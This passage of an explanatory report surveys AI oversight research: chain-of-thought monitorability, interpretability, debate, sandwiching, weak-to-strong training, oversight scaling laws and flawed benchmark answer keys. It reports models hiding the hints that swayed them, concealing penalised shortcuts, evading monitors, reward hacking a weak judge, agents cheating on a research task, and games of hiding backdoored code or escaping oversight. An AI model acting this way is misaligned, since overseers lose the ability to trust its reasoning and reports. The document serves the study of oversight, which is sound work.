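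The reasoning of newer models is also more compressed. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is much shorter and harder for people to follow, and that OpenAI does not intend to accept this trend indefinitely. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra scored lower than earlier models on the company's standard monitorability tests.

Compression alone doesn't make a model's reasoning impossible for people to follow. Secretaries used to learn shorthand in a few months, and researchers could learn a model's abbreviations if these stayed the same. If each new model used different abbreviations, researchers would have to start again each time.

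It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning is to blame. Guan and colleagues found that it had not materially reduced monitorability in the models of 2025, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that it can even make a model's reasoning and answers match more closely. Both papers came out before Astra. The effect probably depends on what else the training rewards, such as short answers or a single language.

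### Readable reasoning that leaves out the cause

In April 2025 Anthropic tested whether models mention what influences their answers. Researchers added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Anthropic also ran an experiment that rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and did not mention the hint.

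The low percentages may exaggerate the problem. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava pointed out in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. A reader of such an explanation would learn the argument but not why the model had looked for it.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes "process", the steps a model took, from "influence", why it gave its answer. Suppose a model recommends one of two suppliers after a long and correct comparison of prices. The comparison may be too complicated to do without writing it out, so all the steps are in the text. The model may still have decided to compare only prices because the user seemed to prefer the cheaper supplier.

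A model can give a false explanation of its reasoning without trying to deceive. In March 2025 Anthropic examined how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of its network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The model had learned to explain addition from people's writing, separately from learning how to add.

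Training can widen the difference between a model's written reasoning and what it does. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. If developers penalise a model for writing about a forbidden shortcut, it may stop mentioning the shortcut and still take it. The same can happen by accident if a grader sees the reasoning. Even when the grader sees only the answer, the same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes one can also change the other. The paper adds a further cause, a reward that favours something the developers did not intend.

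Models have quickly become better at changing their reasoning on request. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this, and took it as good news. In September it gave Astra more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about what its reasoning should look like. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI also acknowledges in its safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests.

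The causes of this change are less clear than its size. In March, OpenAI found that more training after pretraining made open models worse at controlling their reasoning. But in November, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, can make them better at it. Both groups measured what models do under explicit instructions, which may differ from what they do unprompted. UK AISI found that models still struggle to keep specified content out of reasoning tens of thousands of words long. Very long reasoning may therefore remain informative for longer than short reasoning does, although few people will have time to read it.

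### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Developers could train models to write better reasoning, but the models might learn to write whatever a monitor scores highly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that uses no monitor. It rewards reasoning that has high mutual information with the model's output, so someone who has read the reasoning can better predict the output. Suppose a model could give any of four equally likely answers, and its reasoning rules out two of them. The reader's uncertainty falls from two bits to one, so the reasoning carries one bit of information about the answer.

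The researchers tested the method on three models that had been deliberately trained to reason in less monitorable ways, in one case by compressing their reasoning. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been made less monitorable.

This is encouraging evidence that some of the loss is reversible. But a private code could also carry a lot of information about the answer, so the reward alone does not make the text readable to people. Other goals may also conflict with monitorability. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that rewarding each good step in a model's reasoning might make models safer even if it made their reasoning harder to monitor.

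### Looking inside the network

If a language model's written reasoning becomes unreliable, researchers can try to study its computation directly. They studied AlphaZero's chess concepts this way, but a language model deals with far more subjects than chess.

A network's basic units are its neurons, each of which produces a number from the numbers it receives. Researchers came to believe that most neurons do not stand for a single idea, which makes them hard to interpret. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are easier to interpret, but they are a translation of the model's activity and may leave something out.

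Several 2026 studies suggest that researchers may have given up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's activity with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. They then used neurons to trace circuits, the connected parts of a network that cause a particular behaviour.

In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have a single main function. The estimate treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, because they may serve different functions. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November, found that neurons seldom contribute two unrelated concepts at the same time.

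If these results hold for the largest models, researchers can study a model's original neurons and avoid some translation errors. The number of neurons would still be a problem. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 458,752 neurons of the kind these studies examine. At ten minutes each, one person would need 38 working years to study them all. If a tenth of them had no single main function, researchers would have to explain about 46,000 in some other way.

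People could know what each neuron does without knowing why a model acted. Cammarata's 90 per cent is a share of neurons, not the share of a model's behaviour that people can explain.

There is no agreed way to measure that second share, but earlier results suggest it was low. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the source of the addition example, Anthropic said its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours, whereas the Navier–Stokes agents wrote billions of words. The tools have improved since, but they are still far from giving a full account of one long piece of agent work.

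Looking inside a model can be useful even without a full explanation of how it works. A program could watch for patterns of internal activity that usually come before harmful actions. OpenAI is investigating this approach, called activation monitoring. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in November OpenAI also agreed to let Goodfire's researchers analyse the insides of its models to monitor and debug training. A warning from an activation monitor would help people stop a model, but they would need more information to understand what it had been doing.

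### Horvitz and West's three warnings

In June 2026 *Science* published an editorial by Horvitz and West about developments that could make AI harder for people to understand. They were concerned about AI that designs AI, agents whose exchanges drift away from human language, and systems that can model people better than people can model the systems.

OpenAI says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, according to Free Press Journal. A new design, whether proposed by a person or a machine, can make existing oversight methods less useful, as with looped models. If machines propose designs faster than people can study them, interpretability researchers may still be learning how one model works when its successor replaces it. The unread code inside AI companies would make this worse, because it might hold the only record of why a design was chosen.

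Colleagues who work together for years develop abbreviations that a newcomer cannot follow. The language of AI agents can drift in the same way, and agents trained to succeed as a team have even less reason to stay understandable. Air traffic controllers use standard phrases to prevent such drift, and developers could require something similar of agents. Redwood Research (2026) warns of a more drastic change, in which agents pass one another their internal numbers instead of words, leaving a supervisor no text to read. Redwood wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how far their designs allow this.

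There is less direct evidence on how well AI systems model people. In 96 per cent of runs in one UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2's reasoning included the possibility that it was being evaluated. A model can recognise a test without understanding people in general. But a system that could predict which explanations a supervisor would accept could get a wrong one approved. The supervisor might then think they understood the system better when they understood it less.

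### Whether the tools can keep up

The main optimistic reply is that AI also improves the tools for understanding AI. Machines can do much of the work that would take people too long, such as the 38 years of studying neurons. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to new text, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real responses. Just over 1,000 explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

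That is a poor result, but people can test these explanations without trusting the machine that wrote them, which they can't do with many machine-written explanations. A false explanation usually makes false predictions. People can also switch a neuron off and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Better models should be able to write better explanations, and the studies of 2026 suggest that neurons are more explainable than the 2023 scores implied.

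People's understanding of language models may not improve as fast as the models do. People can test an explanation of one neuron in minutes, but an explanation of a two-day task may involve millions of neurons, and a machine would have to select which ones to mention. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to help with monitoring, but thinks it probably won't help fast enough if AI-driven research speeds up pretraining, which he thinks could happen as soon as 2027. He has proposed that developers agree not to exceed certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they reach a set goal in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought.

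## Experiments in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger system

If people can no longer follow a model's code or reasoning, other models might help them judge its work. Researchers can test this now by creating a comprehension gap. They hide a document from the judge, set a short time limit, recruit judges who know little about the subject, or have a small model judge a large one. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often the judge is right with and without help.

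### Whether judging is easier than producing

Most of these methods assume that recognising good work is easier than producing it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. Few people could control the robot's joints well enough to make it do one, but anyone can see whether it did.

The assumption fails for a single move in Go. If AlphaZero plays an unexpected move, only a player of about the same strength can tell whether it is good. Professionals had this problem with AlphaGo's move 37.

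Judging can get harder as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work which found that people have more trouble criticising the output of larger models, but that larger models are also better critics. Many methods therefore use a strong model to help with judging.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing ways to help people supervise AI on tasks where a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts, so that its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without consulting an expert, and the experts grade the results at the end.

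Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic, using existing answer keys instead of experts. One group answered 100 multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Another answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story. Both groups could chat with a language model that often made mistakes.

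| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants using the model did better than people or the model alone because they cross-examined it. They asked it for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, then restarted the conversation and asked again to check whether its answers were consistent. In the story task, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text. They also learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic.

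The set-up made success easier in some ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody supervising a superhuman system could do, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7 per cent between the first and second halves of the work. Bowman and colleagues also left out one of the five people in each group, because these two outperformed the model without help. Excluding them was reasonable, since there was no gap to study, but it made cases where the model's help was useless harder to see.

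Help from the model made people more confident, sometimes too confident. On 84 of the exam questions, the group's combined confidence was 99 per cent, which would be justified if about one answer were wrong, but about 16 were. Some participants had accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

### How debate is supposed to work

Debate gives the judge a second model that has a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and only one can win. The method depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

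Their example of counting primes shows how a judge could settle a question too large to check directly. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob, the other debater, points to a wrong one. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After 20 divisions, only one number is left. The judge only has to check the addition at each step and test whether that last number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

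Irving and colleagues used the theory of computation to work out which questions a judge could settle by watching two systems debate. A judge working alone can answer only questions that it can solve quickly. If a system proposes an answer, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check. If a second system can object, the first needs an answer that the judge will still accept after every possible objection. Each further round of replies extends the range of questions the judge can settle. With enough rounds, a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took.

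The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake in its small task. Real judges are easier to mislead. In a first experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

### Debate about a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate in ordinary language. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not. Over three rounds, each debater argued for one of two possible answers to a question about the story. They could quote the story, and a tool marked the quotations that matched the text.

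Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they saw only the question and the answers. Language models used as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. In another test, called "consultancy", a single adviser argued for one answer and was assigned the wrong one half the time. People scored 78 per cent and models 54 per cent.

Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, because persuasion helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent. Making a lone adviser more persuasive made the judges less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier study with human judges that suggests why. Many errors in that study occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can quote.

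This success depended on the kind of gap the researchers had created. The judges lacked information about the story, though any of them could have understood it if allowed to read it, and the debaters found the right passages for them. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate has a smaller advantage when the judge can also see the text.

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested tasks where the judge lacked ability rather than information, including mathematics, coding and logic. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that, without hidden information, debate in that study did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. These tasks are a better guide than the story experiments because they are closer to supervising a more capable system.

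### Debate with newer models and human judges

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The same model, in a separate role as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge was sometimes far weaker. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 per cent.

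In three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher after a debate than after hearing only from the proposer. Debate made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from rejecting incorrect solutions, for instance after the critic gave an input on which the program failed. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable gain.

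Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked claims much less often once a critic joined, treating the criticism as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company could check both conditions before relying on a debate.

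Carro and colleagues recruited 507 non-experts and asked them about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that such aircraft had never existed. In the main experiment, each person answered a two-option question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again.

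Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read debates, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among people who questioned a single adviser. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the debate group finished only modestly better than chance. It had also started lower and had more mistakes to correct. Each group had only about 80 or 90 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to luck. The improvement within the debate group is stronger evidence than that difference.

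Combining judgments helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined the judgments of small groups in a vote that gave confident members more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

One version of the experiment came close to testing comprehension. After the debate, people answered a different question about the same topic, so they had to apply what they had learned. They scored 58.4 per cent, almost the same as people who answered the debated question. This suggests that they had learned more than which answer to pick, but their score was not significantly better than guessing.

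AI judges did less well in the same study. With no prior belief to start from, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Gemma may have accepted arguments without checking them, like the weak judges Elasky and colleagues describe. The performance of AI judges matters because people are too slow and expensive to judge every debate in training, so developers would want to use models instead.

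### Using debate to train a model

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate still works when a model has a strong incentive to fool the judge. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, determined the reward by judging whether each solution was correct, without seeing the answer key.

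Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic and earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer.

At its best, the model trained with debate solved 74.7 per cent of new problems, compared with 72.6 per cent when the judge had no critic and 77.3 per cent when the reward came from the answer key. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two alternatives (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and stop training in time.

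In early trials, the critic also exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. Its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time. Limiting criticisms to at most 150 words fixed this, but it also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors, which is a serious restriction if the aim is to supervise work that people find hard to understand.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that, when the judge is much weaker than the models, the models work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler claim that the judge can check. This removes the reward for winning an argument, but it helps only if such a claim exists.

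### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Sandwiching and debate are meant to improve the judge's decisions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a strong model could learn the right behaviour from a supervisor that often makes mistakes.

At OpenAI, they trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did imperfectly. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", which is

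(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students nearly always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. When the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed, it recovered nearly 80 per cent. But students usually recovered only about 10 per cent when they had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This is worrying because companies use such predictions to train their models.

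Burns and colleagues think a student can outperform its teacher because it already has most of the relevant knowledge. Someone who has read thousands of film reviews can work out from a badly labelled list that the task is to separate praise from criticism, and then do it better than the person who labelled the list. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's errors. But if a teacher's mistakes follow a simple pattern, the student may learn the pattern.

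The analogy with people supervising superhuman systems is imperfect. GPT-4 was trained on human writing that already included examples of human-level work on these tasks, but no such examples exist for superhuman work. A future model may also predict people so well that it can easily imitate their mistakes. The teacher never comes to understand what the student does, so this method could produce better work that is no easier to comprehend.

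In April 2026, AI agents made much faster progress on the problem than people had. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods on a chat task and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding.

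The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and instructed the student to choose it and ignore the teacher. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries. They could still explain the methods that worked, including one they called alien, which selected training examples partly by whether the student's network represented them as similar to other examples with the same label. Anthropic warns that future methods may be much harder to verify.

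*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained by weak teachers still generally perform worse than models trained on correct answers. The students' errors can become far worse when new examples differ from those in training.

### How the chance of success falls as the gap grows

All these experiments measure oversight at a particular difference in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict what happens as the difference grows. They treated oversight as a game, like chess, and gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as the system trying to escape oversight. If the overseer's rating is *O* and the system's is *S*, the overseer's chance of winning is

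*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *O*)/400)).

The chance is 50 per cent when the ratings are equal, 9 per cent when the overseer is 400 points behind, and 1 per cent when it is 800 points behind.

These ratings measure skill in one game. Engels and colleagues compared them with each model's general rating, which is based on how often users preferred its answers to those of other models. They assumed that a model needs some minimum general ability to play at all, that its skill then rises linearly with general ability, and that beyond some point more ability makes no difference. The slope varies with the game and the role.

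They tested four games. In one, Backdoor Code, the system hides a harmful change in a program and the overseer has to detect it. They estimated that the overseer would succeed 10.0 per cent of the time against a system with a general rating 400 points higher. By the formula above, that success rate corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(1/0.10 − 1) = 382 points in the game itself. If the system gained another 400 points in the game, the overseer's chance of success would fall to about 1.1 per cent.

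The estimates for two other games were similar, at 13.5 per cent for Mafia, a party game about finding a secret traitor, and 9.4 per cent for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company. Debate gave almost no advantage at this gap, because its estimate was 51.7 per cent and a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time.

The numbers are rough. The models that Engels and colleagues tested had general ratings spanning only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so the estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers told them to act deceptively. A model that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently.

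### When a chain of overseers works better

A large gap might be easier to cross in several small steps. People could make sure a slightly stronger model is trustworthy, use it to oversee a stronger one, and repeat the process. Burns and colleagues found that working in steps improved results on chess puzzles, helped only a little on language tasks, and did not help in predicting which answers people prefer.

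Engels and colleagues' formula shows why a chain does not always help. Each step is easier than one big jump, but all the steps have to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. Suppose the system's general rating is 800 points above the first overseer's, and one general point is worth one point in the game for both sides. Suppose also that the game favours the overseer by 400 points when their general ratings are equal. In a single step, the overseer is 800 − 400 = 400 points behind and succeeds 9 per cent of the time.

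With two steps, each overseer faces a system only 400 general points above it. The game's advantage cancels out this gap, so each step has a 50 per cent chance of success and the whole chain has a 25 per cent chance. Four steps raise the chain's chance to 33 per cent. A fifth lowers it slightly, because the extra step adds more risk of failure than the smaller gaps remove.

If the game favours neither side, the chain lowers the chance of success. One step of 800 points succeeds 1 time in 101, while two steps of 400 points both succeed only 1 time in 121. A chain is therefore worth building only if checking is easier than deceiving for models of equal ability, which again assumes that judging is easier than producing.

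The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a flaw that one overseer misses could affect how the next model is judged, so failures would tend to occur together. Even if the chain succeeded, people might understand only its first step, since they would rely on machines for the rest.

### Questions to which nobody knows the answer

The main objection to all these experiments is that they use questions with known answers. Researchers need the answers to measure success, but supervision matters most when nobody has them. Because people have already settled these questions, a clear quotation or calculation may be available to convince a judge. There may be no such decisive evidence in a dispute about whether a new research programme is promising.

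Researchers also use known answers to choose between methods. The Claude agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see how much of the gap each recovered, because the attempts were scored against an answer key. Without one, the researchers could not have told a method that recovered 97 per cent of the gap from one that recovered 23 per cent. Researchers also need an answer key to catch a mistaken belief that two debaters share, since neither will expose it and a judge on an open question sees only that they agree.

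One defence of sandwiching experiments is that engineers often test equipment under known conditions before relying on it elsewhere. The non-experts work without the answers, so a method that succeeds on many different tasks has at least not depended on the judge knowing them. This is a good reason to run the experiments, but it justifies more confidence in negative results than in positive ones. People who accept confident errors on exam questions will probably also accept them on harder questions, but success on exam questions may not carry over.

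Researchers could reduce the problem by choosing questions whose answers will be known later. In mathematics, a mechanical proof check can sometimes settle a question that nobody had answered. A company could ask people to judge a machine's argument before running the check, and see how often their judgments were correct.

### Whether companies use these methods

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies do have models check other models' work, as Anthropic does with its automated code reviewer, but such a check does not in itself help a weaker judge assess a stronger system. Companies keep many details of their training secret, so some may use these methods without saying so.

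According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, it is too early to rank oversight methods for agents in production. Some of the best results come from mathematics, where people or programs can grade individual steps, but open-ended work often has no steps that can be graded this way.

Wen and colleagues tried one of the Claude agents' leading ideas on Anthropic's production training system, using it to train Claude Sonnet 4 to predict which answers people would find more helpful. The score rose by half a point, which was within random variation. They suspect the lack of a clear gain was due to their set-up, which tested only one idea and used a simple way of reading the model's preferences.

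## Tests and forecasts: how a gap would be noticed

Most tests of AI systems, like the experiments with weaker judges, rely on answers that human experts have already worked out. Once a system makes fewer mistakes than those experts, a low mark may mean that the experts were wrong.

### A test that outgrew its answer key

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Without AI, a leading specialist could do a typical one in about a day or less, while physicists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it, for example from five dimensions to four, so that nobody could look up the answer. Where possible, the researchers asked for numbers instead of formulas, because a program can mark them and they are unlikely to be guessed.

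OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, at an average cost of under $3. The only problem it missed, which no model solved, was to find the equation for a given curve.

Astra's score looked lower at first because the researchers thought it had got several other problems wrong. When they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the contributors' solutions. After the contributors corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case.

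These corrections show that Astra was more reliable than some leading specialists at calculations in their own fields. The specialists could find their mistakes once they had a reason to look, so the corrections don't show a comprehension gap.

### How an imperfect key hides progress

Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on five of 100 questions. A model that answers all 100 correctly scores only 95. Another model, trained on the same textbooks that the key's writers used, shares some of their misconceptions. It correctly answers 93 of the 95 questions the key has right, and gives the key's wrong answer on four of the other five. It scores 97, despite making at least six mistakes.

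If 5% of a test's answer key is wrong, a model can score above 95% only by repeating some of the key's errors. If a model stopped making those errors, its score would fall, and a developer who trusted the scores would choose the worse model. The test therefore stops measuring progress at about the point where a model becomes more reliable than the people who wrote the key.

Real answer keys often contain far more errors than this. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, written and vetted by experts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By 12 June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original set.

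Answer keys for physics tests have similar problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to find out why 308 answers on six tests had been marked wrong. Only 19 were the model's own errors. Faulty questions or answer keys accounted for 194, and in the other 95 cases the grader had rejected a correct answer. One automatic grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, an equal expression.

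Correcting these faults raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, from 47 to 79 per cent. But the auditors had checked only questions that the model failed on every attempt, and they dropped 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. Removing 86 failed questions would by itself raise a score of 47 per cent to about 82 per cent. The auditors also could not find questions where the model and the answer key made the same mistake, because those answers had been marked correct.

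*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from the same exam, chosen regardless of whether models had failed them, and judged 16 of the answer keys to be wrong. This kind of review can find shared mistakes, but it takes more work because somebody has to solve every question again.

### When the model corrects the expert

If models increasingly correct experts rather than the other way round, the models are becoming more reliable than the people who test them. A count of corrections would miss the mistakes that both make. It could also include false corrections, if experts give way too easily when a famous model's answer differs from theirs. Experts could guard against this by solving the problem again before they see the model's answer.

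Counting the disagreements that nobody can settle is more informative about comprehension. If an expert and a model reach different answers, and the expert can find no mistake in either calculation after weeks of work, the model may be using something the expert doesn't understand. Such disagreements seem to be rare so far. On two of the tests that Ansari and colleagues audited, the physicists tried to repair faulty questions instead of dropping them. They had to give up on only three of 106, and a question can be impossible to repair just because it is badly written.

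### Contradictions between a model's own answers

People can catch some of a model's errors without knowing the right answer. In a second round, Chandra and colleagues had the models work without internet access. Astra rejected as impossible two problems that it solved when it could search the web, and anyone can see that those results contradict each other.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests AI systems by looking for answers that break simple logical rules. A superhuman chess program gave opposite evaluations to boards that were equivalent under the rules of chess. GPT-4's forecasts for a sports record went up and down over the years, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a crime to the defendant's history.

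In later work, Paleka and others measured how much money someone could make from a forecaster's contradictions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60 per cent chance of winning, and will pay 60 cents for a bet on either that returns a dollar if that candidate wins. Someone who sells it both bets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The researchers found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, so people can learn something about a forecast's quality before the event.

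Consistency is weak evidence of knowledge, however. A forecaster who gives every event and its opposite a 50 per cent chance passes that check without knowing anything. A model's answers can also follow consistently from a false theory, and developers could train a model to pass the checks. The method is therefore better at exposing overrated systems than at confirming that a system exceeds human understanding.

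### Predictions and constructions that anyone can check

A model gives much better evidence of superior ability when it does something nobody else can do, in a form that anyone can check. Working with Claude, Levent Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he presented in July 2026. The conjecture is about formulas that turn one point in space into another. The conjecture is that if a certain quantity calculated from the formulas is the same everywhere, and not zero, other formulas of the same kind can undo the change. A good student with algebra software could check a counterexample by calculating that quantity and showing that two different points end up in the same place.

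Researchers can build entire tests this way. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems of Paul Erdős and accepted a solution only if Lean verified it. Because no human solutions exist, the test has no answer key that could contain errors. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved 3 per cent and four other models solved none. But scores near zero barely distinguish between models, and once somebody publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training.

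Forecasts are also easy to check once the outcome is known. In September 2026, an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that a developer of another system turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. The second result is weaker evidence, because the most successful of thousands of bettors has usually been lucky as well as skilful.

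Forecasting tournaments leave out many of the questions that matter most. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points to conditional questions, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. If the city does not cut the budget, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

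Success of this kind also reveals little about comprehension. People can check a counterexample without learning how to find the next one, and a system that forecasts better than people may simply have read more. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes an AI forecaster that read election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. In half an hour it could do research that would take the author a week. The author could still follow each step, so this is a gap in volume rather than comprehension.

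### Explanations that do not help with the next problem

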